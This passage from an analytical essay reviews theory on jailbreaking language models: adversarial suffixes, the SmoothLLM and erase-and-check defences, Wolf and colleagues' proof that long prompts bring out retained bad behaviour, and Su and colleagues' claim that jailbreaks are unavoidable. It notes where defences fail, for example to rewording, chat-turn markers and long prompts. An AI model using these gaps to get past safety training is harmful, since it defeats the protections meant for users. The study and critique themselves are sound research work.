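up to smaller logarithmic factors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who adds a suffix of 20 tokens has 10<sup>100</sup> to choose from, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 230. A suffix of 40 tokens doubles it to about 460. The amount of data therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the attack, although the number of attacks grows exponentially. This is strong evidence against the idea that a developer needs a training example for every possible attack.

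The result is consistent with the exponential bound for conjunctions, because in that setting flipping bits can turn a harmless string into a harmful one, so even the correct rule isn't robust in the fixed-label sense. But the result doesn't give developers a practical method. The VC dimension of a network with billions of parameters is enormous and may itself grow with input length. The method also needs rules that are right on all 10<sup>100</sup> altered forms of each example, and the theorem gives no upper limit on the computing power needed to find them.

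### Networks that are too small

More data won't help if the network is too small to represent a robust rule. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that for some data, the number of parameters needed to represent such a rule must grow exponentially with the number of coordinates $d$. This holds even when a flat surface separates the two classes perfectly and every point is well away from all points of the other class.

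The construction starts with points on a grid with, say, ten positions along each of $d-1$ coordinates. It then moves each of the $10^{d-1}$ points slightly up or down, arbitrarily, along the last coordinate. Points that moved up belong to one class and points that moved down to the other, so without an attacker the last coordinate alone determines the class. An attacker can erase this clue by pushing every point back to the middle level. A robust network then has to memorize, in effect, a separate arbitrary label for nearly every grid point, but the storage capacity of ordinary networks grows only polynomially with their size.

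The same construction also requires exponentially many examples. If the pattern is random, the learner's answer at the middle level is right only half the time for any grid point it hasn't seen. This is the coin-toss labelling from the discussion of Rivasseau's claim, except that the data looks easy until the attacker removes the clue.

Real data has more structure. Li and colleagues show that if the data lies on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface within the larger space, then under some technical conditions the exponent depends on $k$ times a logarithm of $d$, rather than on $d$ itself. They cite work that compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to about ten numbers each. The growth is still exponential in $k$, and it isn't clear what $k$ would be for harmful requests in ordinary language.

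Fitting the training data is much easier. A network with roughly $N\times d$ parameters can be right on every altered form of $N$ well-separated examples. A developer may therefore see no successful attacks on the training requests and still have a model that is easy to attack on new ones. A later paper, *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025), adds that ordinary training favours simple, easily fitted features over complex, robust ones. It proves that networks may generalise poorly under attack when the altered data is harder to fit.

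### Learning from counterexamples

Adversarial training searches for inputs that a model gets wrong, rather than relying on random examples to reveal them. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) studied an idealised learner that can also search for its own mistakes. The learner proposes a rule and picks a training example. An oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers, then either confirms that the rule is right on every input within a distance $\lambda$ of that example or returns a counterexample.

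For conjunctions, which may now also require some bits to be 0, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the strictest rule, which imposes all $2n$ possible conditions (every bit must be 1, and every bit must be 0) and so calls nothing harmful.
2. Ask the oracle about a training example. Any counterexample it returns is a harmful string that the rule missed.
3. Delete every condition that the counterexample violates. There is always at least one.
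4. Ask again until the oracle finds no mistake near this example, then go on to the next.

The learner can make at most $2n$ deletions, and a deletion never invalidates an example the oracle has already confirmed. If $\lambda$ equals the attack budget, the learner needs about 11,300 examples and at most about 11,500 questions to reach a robust error of 1% with 95% confidence on 100-bit strings. These numbers don't depend on the size of the budget, and the data may come from any source. With random examples alone and a budget of 20 bits, a learner still had an even chance of learning nothing after 381 billion examples.

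The learner needs the counterexamples. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if it can only ask for the labels of altered inputs it chooses itself, and so has to search by trial and error, the number of examples and questions it needs is again exponential in the budget.

The search must also reach as far as the attacker can. Suppose the training data contains only the all-zeros string. Under one rule, a string is harmful when its first 20 bits are all 1, and under another, when its first 21 bits are. An oracle limited to strings within 19 bits of the training data gives the same answers under both rules, but an attacker who can flip 20 bits can reach a string that the two rules label differently. If the search distance $\lambda$ is even one bit smaller than the attacker's budget, no number of questions guarantees robustness for every data source. This is a worst-case result, whereas Fu and colleagues'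 square-root result, on how far training with short attacks protects against longer ones, uses a much more specific model.

Gourdeau and colleagues themselves describe such queries as a form of adversarial training. Both methods look for failures near known examples and correct the rule, and both can find informative inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. There are three important differences:

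- **The search can miss attacks.** When the oracle finds no counterexample, there is none. When an automated search finds no attack, there may still be one, as with one of the retrained models in the "purple" experiment.
- **The attacker may have no fixed budget.** The guarantee needs a known limit on how far an attack can move from a training example. A user of a chatbot can rewrite a request entirely or add hundreds of thousands of tokens.
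- **Corrections may not last.** Each deletion brings the conjunction learner closer to the right rule. Training a language model on one attack changes parameters that affect its answers to many other inputs, and nobody has a comparable count of how many corrections it needs.

Even with a perfect oracle, the cycle of attack and correction can go on forever. Suppose the learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1. An attacker with unlimited precision can always return a counterexample between the learner's current guess and the true threshold. If the attacker can only use counterexamples at least 0.001 away from both, Gourdeau and colleagues' bound allows at most eight mistakes. Text consists of separate tokens, so inputs of limited length allow only a finite number of corrections, but that number may still be far too large for the limit to be useful.

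### Guarantees against bounded attacks

Developers can also add a procedure around the model instead of changing the model itself. In 2023, two research groups proposed defences of this kind with mathematical guarantees.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, use the fact that suffixes from automated searches are fragile. Changing a tenth of the characters in such a suffix could bring its success rate below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in every copy, runs the model on all of them, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. If one altered copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the defence succeeds with probability

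$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

The calculation of $\alpha$ assumes that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. For example, suppose a prompt of 200 characters includes a suffix of 100, and the defence changes 20 characters. About ten of the changes fall in the suffix. If $k$ is 5, $\alpha$ is above 99%, but if $k$ is 15, $\alpha$ is below 2%. The vote magnifies this difference, so with ten copies the defence almost always stops the attack when $k$ is 5 and almost never when $k$ is 15.

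The number of copies doesn't have to grow with the length of the attack. If $k$ stays the same, a longer suffix is even easier to break because more of the random changes fall in it. The weak point is the assumption about $k$, which describes attacks that depend on exact characters. The formula gives no guarantee against a request in ordinary language that the model still understands with typing errors. To stop attacks that survive more changes, the developer has to change more characters in every prompt, including harmless ones. In Robey and colleagues' tests, the defence reduced the success rates of four attack methods, at least two of them to near zero, and it withstood one type of attack adapted to it.

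Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to $L$ tokens, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by removing between one and $L$ tokens from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. If an attacker appends any suffix of at most $L$ tokens to a harmful request, one version is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the prompt as long as the filter labels that request harmful.

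Erase-and-check covers all 10<sup>100</sup> possible suffixes of 20 tokens with 21 runs of a safety filter and no training on attacks. Using Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests. A small classifier trained for the task recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test set. When set to guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless prompts and the classifier version let through 98%.

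The cost rises steeply when the added tokens can be anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including up to 20 added by the attacker, the approximate number of filter runs is:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Growth in filter runs | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $L$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | $nL$ | 2,000 |
| In two blocks of up to 20 each | $(nL)^2$ | 4 million |
| Scattered anywhere | $n^L$ | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

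Here $n$ is the length of the whole prompt. In the tests with scattered tokens, the small classifier took 0.32 seconds per prompt when it allowed for two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for four, and 28.11 seconds for six.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords, translates or disguises the request, none of the shortened versions is the plain request the filter recognises. Erasing tokens can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, erasing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that any good filter should block.

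More filter runs also create more chances for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000, independently each time, 21 runs would block about 2% of harmless prompts. A million-token prompt whose second half might be an attack would need about 500,000 runs, which would process about 375 billion tokens in total. At the same error rate, the procedure would block practically every harmless prompt of that length.

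## The proof that a long enough prompt brings out any behaviour the model retains

Long prompts increase the computation that a defence like erase-and-check needs, and they may also help an attacker more directly. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that if a model retains a certain kind of tendency to behave badly, however weak, some prompt will make that tendency dominate the model's behaviour. They also calculate a length at which such a prompt must exist.

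The proof uses a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, the framework assumes that every sentence has a correct score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score after a prompt is the average score of the sentences it might produce next. The framework covers more than jailbreaks, since the behaviour can be anything that sentences show to varying degrees.

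### Two components and Bayes' rule

Suppose an anonymous letter comes from one of two people, and the odds that the ruder one wrote it start at one to a million. The ruder person is 1,000 times as likely as the other to write the letter's first sentence. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by 1,000 to get one to a thousand. After a second such sentence the odds are even, and after a third they are 1,000 to one that the ruder person wrote it.

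Wolf and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a language model. They write the probability that the model gives to a text $s$ as a mixture:

$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The components are probability distributions over texts, not separate parts of the network. The idea is that a model learns from many sources, some nastier than others, and we can divide them into two groups.

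Once the model has read a prompt $s$, the weight of the bad component becomes

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}$$

Safety training may make $\alpha$ tiny, but a prompt that is far more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ can still bring $w(s)$ close to 1.

The theorem needs two more quantities. The first, $\beta$, measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. When a prompt and the sentence after it are both drawn from $P_-$, the ratio of that sentence's probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$, given the prompt, must have an average natural logarithm above $\beta$, however long the prompt is. In the example of the letter, the logarithm is $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. The second quantity, $\gamma$, is a negative number that the bad component's average score must not exceed after any prompt.

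### A sufficient length

Theorem 1 states that there is a prompt of

$$n=\frac{\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4}{\beta}$$

sentences after which the whole model's score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is any small margin we choose. The proof has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ sentences from $P_-$, one after another. Each adds more than $\beta$ on average to the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. At least one possible prompt must do as well as the average, so there is a prompt that is more than $e^{\beta n}$ times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$.
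2. By the formula for $w(s)$, this prompt leaves the good component with a weight below $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$.
3. The scores of the two components differ by at most 2, so the model's score is within $2e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$ of the bad component's. At the length given by the theorem, that is $\varepsilon/2$.

Wolf and colleagues use their experiments to suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 24, the bad component starts with a weight of about four in 100 billion. With $\beta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the sufficient length is $(24+2.3+1.4)/10$, or about 2.8 sentences. If each sentence adds exactly 10 to the logarithm, the bad component's weight is below one in a million after one sentence, 1.8% after two and 99.8% after three. Across the suggested values, the sufficient length ranges from about one to seven sentences.

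Making bad behaviour rarer helps little, because the prompt length needed to bring it out depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm. In the example, making the bad component a million times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by only 1.4 sentences.

Theorem 1 proves only that a working prompt exists, but Wolf and colleagues also prove that most prompts drawn from $P_-$ work if they are long enough. With the same values, and if the evidence varies little from one sentence to the next, six-sentence prompts succeed at least 90% of the time. An attacker with a source of text that resembles $P_-$ would then not need to search for a working prompt.

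### System prompts, conversations and choosing the best answer

Three further theorems consider common protections. The theorems on system prompts and conversations need extra assumptions, including an upper limit $\beta'$ on the average evidence that a sentence from the good component provides for that component.

A protective system prompt of $|s_0|$ sentences increases the sufficient length by

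$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}}+1$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the evidence varies and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For one behaviour, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 20, $\beta'$ at 30 and $\sigma/\beta$ at 0.35. With $\delta=0.1$, a system prompt of ten sentences then adds 19.5 sentences to the attack. Rivasseau expected a system prompt to lose influence as its share of the text shrinks. In this theory its evidence never fades, but an attacker can outweigh it by adding more text.

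In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context and count as evidence for the good component. The user has to offset that evidence, so the attack needs more text than it would in a single prompt. With the values above, five refusals of two sentences each add 37.5 sentences to the total.

Rivasseau's regular reminders would presumably work in a similar way. If a typical reminder sentence adds at most 30 in favour of the good component and a typical attacking sentence adds at least 20 against it, reminders would have to make up at least 40% of the text to hold off the attack, and a 5% share would only delay it.

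The last theorem concerns a developer who generates $n$ answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one. The user sees a bad answer only if all $n$ are bad, so the prompt must push the good component's weight well below $1/n$. This adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt. With $\beta=10$, generating 1,000 answers takes the developer 1,000 times as much computation but lengthens the attacker's prompt by only 0.7 of a sentence.

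### What a longer context requires

Suppose a model accepts at most $L$ sentences. To keep Theorem 1 from guaranteeing an attack within that limit, the developer needs

$$\alpha<\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\beta L}$$

With $\beta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\alpha$ must be below about 10<sup>−42</sup> for ten sentences and 2 × 10<sup>−433</sup> for a hundred. A million tokens hold about 40,000 sentences of 25 tokens, so $\alpha$ would have to be below roughly 10<sup>−173,700</sup> for a prompt of that length.

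This exponential requirement applies to the probability $\alpha$, and the theorem does not establish how $\alpha$ depends on the number of training examples. If every additional example halved $\alpha$, about 1,400 examples would bring it from $e^{-24}$ to the level needed for a hundred sentences, and the number of examples needed would grow only in proportion to $L$. If $\alpha$ instead fell in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of examples, $m$ would have to grow like $e^{\beta L}$. That would give something like Rivasseau's bound, but neither he nor Wolf and colleagues show that training works this way.

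Meeting the requirement wouldn't make a model safe either, because the theorem only gives a length that is enough for an attack. Much shorter attacks may exist, including ones that look nothing like text from the bad component.

### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, using two behaviours: agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Since nobody knows how to extract the true components from a model, they used stand-ins. $P_-$ was a copy of the model trained further on statements that displayed the bad behaviour, and $P_+$ was the original chat model. They estimated $\beta$ at about 20 for agreeableness and roughly half that for opposition to immigration.

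In a second experiment, they had a bad stand-in generate ten prompts and gave these to the chat model one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they collected 32 answers and classified them by hand. On agreeableness, the chat model began to misbehave after about three sentences. They also estimated $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ separately, from how quickly the chat model's probabilities approached those of the stand-in, and again got about 3. A default system prompt delayed the misbehaviour by about one sentence.

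The agreement is encouraging for the theory, but expressing a disagreeable opinion is very different from giving instructions for a weapon. The researchers also judged each answer only by its first sentence.

The format of the text made a large difference in the two experiments. In the first, the text consisted of plain statements, and the chat model continued to behave well. Wolf and colleagues chose this format because they needed a well-behaved model to compare with the bad one. In the second experiment, the stand-in's text included the markers that separate turns in a chat, and the chat model began to behave badly.

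The chat model's resistance to plain text is hard to reconcile with the suggested values of $\alpha$. A mixture that contains $P_-$ with weight $\alpha$ gives every text at least $\alpha$ times the probability that $P_-$ gives it, so the total evidence for $P_-$ over the whole model cannot exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. If the measured gap of 20 per sentence held for five sentences, $\log(1/\alpha)$ would have to be at least 100 for this stand-in, whereas the suggested values give 18 to 30. A model can therefore resist much text typical of bad behaviour, and the attack's success depended on the format as well as the content.

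Wolf and colleagues also tested the version of Llama 2 13B without safety training. Its estimated $\beta$ was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has a larger effect. For example, if training lowered $\alpha$ from $e^{-6}$ to $e^{-24}$ and raised $\beta$ from 2 to 10, the sufficient length would fall from 4.8 sentences to 2.8. In the test, though, safety training helped against the shortest prompts. After one sentence, the model without it gave some bad answers, while the chat model still gave only good ones.

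### Whether a bad component persists

We can write any probability distribution as a mixture of two others, so the mixture alone is a weak assumption. The strong assumption is that one component keeps a fixed weight at every text length and stays bad whatever the prompt.

A model that ignores its prompt and produces a bad sentence 1% of the time retains the bad behaviour, but no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because an always-bad component of this model has no fixed weight $\alpha$. A text of $L$ sentences is bad throughout with probability $0.01^L$, so the component's weight shrinks by a factor of 100 with every sentence. Each bad sentence in the prompt raises the odds of that component by the same factor, which only offsets the loss.

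Since $0.01^L$ equals $e^{-4.6L}$, this model meets the exponential requirement at every length. A model can reach even an $\alpha$ of 10<sup>−433</sup> just by keeping a fixed chance of returning to good behaviour after each sentence. Meeting the requirement does not guarantee safety, because one answer in a hundred is still bad.

Real models respond to their prompts, but they can ignore parts of them or change character halfway through a text. The theorem requires the bad component to have a negative average score even after a long run of kind sentences or a plea to stop. Splitting the training sources into nastier and nicer ones doesn't ensure this, since people apologise even on the nastiest forums, and villains in novels sometimes reform. Safety training could also teach a model to treat a long run of abuse as a reason to refuse. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their two components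 are only one way to model the personas a language model can adopt, and leave more realistic versions to later work.

The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, so it would not apply if a developer removed the bad component altogether, for instance by removing the harmful knowledge behind it. This weight must not shrink as texts get longer. A standard model gives every token some probability unless the software discards the unlikely ones, but the crude model shows that a positive probability for every bad text is not enough for the theorem to apply.

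Scoring single sentences also ignores the rest of the response. A model counts as misaligned if it produces one rude sentence and then apologises, but may not if it gives a dangerous recipe in innocent-looking sentences. Wolf and colleagues note that one could score paragraphs instead, which would change the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The later proof by Su and colleagues treats longer pieces of text as the model's basic outputs.

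### How quickly evidence adds up

Two later groups tested whether examples in a prompt shift a model's behaviour as Bayes' rule predicts. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve that separates a behaviour's starting weight from the effect of each example. They fitted it to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. This training lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviours, but enough examples still brought them out, much as Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts.

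That doesn't show that the models follow Bayes' rule. Across seven instruction-trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve had an average relative error of 16.3%, and three curves with no Bayesian basis had errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that the Bayesian account is compatible with the data. They also found that, in small models trained on artificial data, a training method that contrasts preferred with rejected outputs changed more than the starting weights, so training may be able to do more than lower $\alpha$.

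Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that evidence builds up more slowly than in Theorem 1. They gave models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions answered in the manner of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The logarithm of the odds that the model would adopt the persona followed

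$$b+gN^{p}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ reflects the starting odds, $g$ is the strength of the evidence, and $p$ is below 1, so each new example counts for less than the one before. Setting the expression to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{b}{g}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $b=-24$ and $g=10$, the predicted switching point is 2.4 examples if $p=1$ and 5.8 if $p=0.5$. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.91 to 0.97. A 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

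The requirement on $\alpha$ is much less severe if evidence builds up more slowly. If evidence grows as $L^p$, the requirement is roughly $e^{-\beta L^p}$ instead of $e^{-\beta L}$. For a hundred sentences with $\beta=10$ and $p=0.5$, the exponential factor is about 10<sup>−43</sup> instead of 10<sup>−434</sup>. Wolf and colleagues showed that a long enough prompt still succeeds under this kind of slowdown, because the total evidence keeps growing without limit. If the total levelled off, a sufficiently small $\alpha$ would keep the theorem from applying at any length. We can't tell from tests with at most 128 short examples which of these happens over a million tokens.

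### Steering the model while it runs

The theorem covers only models that stay fixed once training ends. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, studied a defence that falls outside it. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal values while it produces an answer, to push it towards good behaviour. If $B_0$ is the model's score without steering and $r$ is the strength of the push, the score with steering is at least

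$$\tanh\big(kr+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0\big)$$

The constant $k$ depends on the model and on how cleanly the added numbers separate good answers from bad. Its estimated value is between 0.1 and 3. As the strength $r$ grows, the bound approaches a perfect score of 1, so for any single prompt, some strength makes a good answer nearly certain. If a prompt makes 99.9% of answers bad and $k=1$, a strength of about 3.5 guarantees that at least half the answers are good, and about 6.9 guarantees 99.9%. The proof assumes that a flat boundary separates good from bad answers inside the model and that the added numbers push across it.

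Steering reduces helpfulness, measured as the probability of a correct answer to an ordinary question. When steering is weak, the upper bound on helpfulness falls with the square of the steering strength, while good behaviour improves in direct proportion to the strength, so weak steering can be worthwhile. Strong steering drives the bound towards zero.

A fixed amount of steering may still fail against a long enough prompt. The steering strength must rise by $5/k$ for each further sentence of a Theorem 1 attack with $\beta=10$ in the worst case, where the bad component never produces a good answer. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that moderate steering shifts the odds by a constant amount, which further examples can offset. Under very strong steering, the models' yes-or-no answers became no better than chance.

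## The statistical proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires an ill-behaved component whose weight doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. In *Mission Impossible*, Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming such a component. They argue that, among all the answers a model might give to a harmful request, safety training can't move the model far enough from the harmful ones to stop an attacker from getting them. In their abstract, they call jailbreaking "unpreventable under reasonable assumptions", the phrase Rivasseau later used.

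### Queries and concepts

Su and colleagues split every prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is the wording around it. In "Tell me how to build a bomb", the concept is "build a bomb" and the query is "Tell me how to". Framing the same request as fiction changes only the query. The attacker can choose any query but must keep the concept.

The proof also assumes an ideal source of knowledge, which the model learns to imitate. For every prompt, this source assigns a probability to each possible answer. The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only makes some of them more likely than others. A concept is harmful if the source gives harmful answers a total probability of at least $1-\eta$ under every query, where $\eta$ is a small number.

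The split between query and concept is not always clear. The query "Explain why it is illegal to" can be combined with "build a bomb", but the answers would mostly be harmless. Under the definition, either building a bomb is not a harmful concept or the words about legality are part of the concept. Su and colleagues choose the second option, saying that a query that changes which answers are possible should count partly as concept. This keeps the framework consistent, but it covers fewer attacks, because an attacker who breaks a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions, or who pastes a technical document into the prompt, has changed the concept.

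### Learning harmful text from the training data

The paper's first theorem is about the model before safety training. It measures how closely the model imitates the ideal source by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of answers. If the source assigns harmful answers a probability of 95% and the distance is 0.1, the model assigns them at least 85%.

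Let $\mu$ be the share of training prompts that have a harmful concept and $N$ the number of training prompts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average distance on harmful prompts is at most

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

where $\hat R$ is the average distance on the training prompts. $K$ measures how far training moved the model's parameters from their starting distribution, and Su and colleagues estimate it as roughly the number of parameters. A model that fits its training data well should therefore reproduce the harmful part too. More training examples make the bound tighter, so in this theorem extra data makes the imitation of harmful text more certain.

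The numbers are less convincing than the idea. For a billion parameters and 10 billion prompts, the square root is about 0.22. Su and colleagues call the bound meaningful because this is below 1, but it must still be divided by $\mu$. They mention an estimate that 0.2% of Llama 2's training documents were harmful, which they consider far too low. With that figure the bound is about 110. Since the distance can never exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless harmful prompts make up more than 22% of the data. Still, few people would dispute the conclusion, since developers train models to refuse because the models pick up harmful material from their data.

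### The space of possible answers

The second theorem concerns the model after safety training. Suppose a harmful request has only three possible answers. The model's probabilities for them add up to 1, so we can draw them as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one answer has probability 1, and at the centre, all three are equally likely. With $n$ possible answers, the triangle becomes a simplex, a shape with $n$ corners in $n-1$ dimensions.

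The harmful zone is the part of the simplex where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least $p$. A query jailbreaks the model if it moves the model's point into this zone. An attacker then needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get one harmful answer. Su and colleagues say that $p$ should be very small.

The point's position depends on how training turned out. Su and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw from the models that safety training could produce. They assume that an attacker can move the point by up to $\varepsilon$ towards the harmful zone.

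The proof compares volumes, a method that earlier researchers used on image classifiers. Suppose a player's darts land nowhere more than twice as densely as darts thrown completely at random. The chance of hitting any region is then at most twice that region's share of the board. The theorem applies the same reasoning to the simplex:

1. Calculate the harmful zone's share of the simplex. It equals the probability of getting fewer heads than there are harmful answers in $n-1$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.
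2. Enlarge the zone to include every point from which the attacker can reach it.
3. Take the share of the simplex that is left and multiply it by $\gamma_s$, the factor by which trained models may crowd together there. The result is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a model out of the attacker's reach.

Theorem 2 therefore states that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

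$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big),\qquad a_\varepsilon=\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $n$ is the number of possible answers to the request, and $|E_h|$ is the number of harmful ones.
- $p$ is the total probability of harmful answers at which the model counts as jailbroken.
- $\varepsilon$ is the distance by which the attacker can move the model's probabilities.
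- $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below $z$. It approximates the coin-toss calculation.
- $\gamma_s$ is the highest density of trained models anywhere outside the attacker's reach, divided by the density that a uniformly random draw would have. It is 0 if training never produces a model there, and it has no upper limit.

The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over the attacker's attempts. A bound of 85% means that at least 85% of those models have a jailbreak for this request. These include models that give harmful answers to the plain request.

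The formula contains neither input length nor the number of training examples, so it doesn't support Rivasseau's exponential. Longer prompts might still give an attacker a larger $\varepsilon$, and more safety training might change $\gamma_s$ or the set of possible answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a request has 1,001 possible answers, 81 of them harmful, and let $p$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.1. Then

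$$a_\varepsilon=\frac{80-100}{\sqrt{90}}+0.1\sqrt{1000}\approx-2.11+3.16=1.05$$

and $\Phi(1.05)$ is about 0.85. If $\gamma_s=1$, a jailbreak exists with a probability of at least 85%. If $\gamma_s=3$, the guarantee falls to about 56%, and above about 7 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. The proof measures $\varepsilon$ by adding up the absolute changes in all the answers' probabilities. If an attacker moves 5% of the probability from safe answers to harmful ones, the safe answers lose 0.05 and the harmful ones gain 0.05, for a distance of 0.1. So an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can raise the total for harmful answers by five percentage points. (If $\varepsilon$ were a total variation distance, as in the first theorem, it would be ten.)

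A uniformly random point in the simplex gives the 81 harmful answers about 8.1% of the probability, and rarely less than 5%. Adding five percentage points therefore almost always takes their share past the 10% threshold. Calculated directly, the probability of a jailbreak at $\gamma_s=1$ is above 99.99%, and the guarantee holds until $\gamma_s$ reaches roughly 50,000.

### Safety training is not a random draw

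But $\gamma_s=1$ describes safety training that avoids harmful answers no better than choosing probabilities at random. A typical model from such training would give a harmful answer to one in twelve plain requests, even without an attack.

Suppose instead that training always brings the total probability of harmful answers below 1%. Fewer than one in 10<sup>45</sup> points of the simplex, by volume, satisfy this. Since every trained model lies in this region, $\gamma_s$ must be greater than 10<sup>45</sup>, and the bound guarantees nothing in either form. This is the right result, because an attacker who adds five percentage points to 1% reaches only 6%.

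Su and colleagues state this condition themselves, saying that the model is probably open to jailbreaks as long as training doesn't concentrate it in an extremely safe area. They don't estimate $\gamma_s$ for any real model. Safety training is meant to concentrate the model in a safe area, so the word "unavoidable" in the theorem's title assumes much of what a sceptic would want proved. With so many dimensions, nearly all of the simplex lies close to the average of 8.1%, so even moderately successful training produces an enormous $\gamma_s$.

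### The attacker's assumed power

Su and colleagues suggest that $\varepsilon$ could represent the computing power an attacker spends on finding a query, but they don't derive it from any property of the model. Wolf and colleagues do calculate how far a prompt of a given length shifts the model's behaviour, though they also rely on strong assumptions.

Adversarial training tries to reduce $\varepsilon$. Han and colleagues, for example, trained models to respond to a jailbreak version of a request as they would to the plain one. If this worked perfectly, $\varepsilon$ would be 0 and the bound in the worked example would fall from 85% to about 2%. But the theorem assumes the attacker can shift every model by the same amount, including those trained this way.

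The choice of $p$ can make the result true by assumption. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker can always raise the probability of a harmful answer by five percentage points. If $p$ is 5% or less, that is enough to jailbreak any model, even one that never gives a harmful answer to the plain request. Su and colleagues want $p$ to be very small, so in the cases they care about, the result follows mostly from the assumption about the attacker.

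A small $p$ is reasonable when the attacker can easily make many attempts and recognise a good answer. Someone who wants an insulting poem can ask a hundred times and pick one. One working chemical synthesis among a hundred answers is much less useful, because telling it from the wrong ones takes expertise or laboratory tests.

### Which answers remain possible

The theorem also assumes that harmful answers stay in the support after safety training, along with safe answers and comparatively few irrelevant ones. Su and colleagues mean this to exclude a useless model that gives the same response to everything. But the formal assumption applies to each harmful concept separately, so it also excludes a model many developers would want, one that gives every harmful request the same fixed refusal and answers all other requests normally. Such a model is hard to build in practice because it must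 recognise a harmful request in any wording, a problem the theorem doesn't address.

Some evidence supports the assumption. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got a variety of harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing how tokens were sampled. Using a search, Lin and colleagues also found harmful answers to most prompts for one model under such a sampling setting, but to very few prompts for a model with latent adversarial training.

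Whether real models meet the assumption depends on how the software chooses tokens. If it can draw any token, every text has some probability, so the support contains all the harmful answers but also every string of gibberish. Gibberish vastly outnumbers sensible answers, which contradicts the assumption that irrelevant answers are few. Drawing only from the most likely tokens removes the gibberish but may also remove some or all of the harmful answers. A separate safety filter could also remove harmful answers before the user sees them, though other proofs address whether any filter can catch them all.

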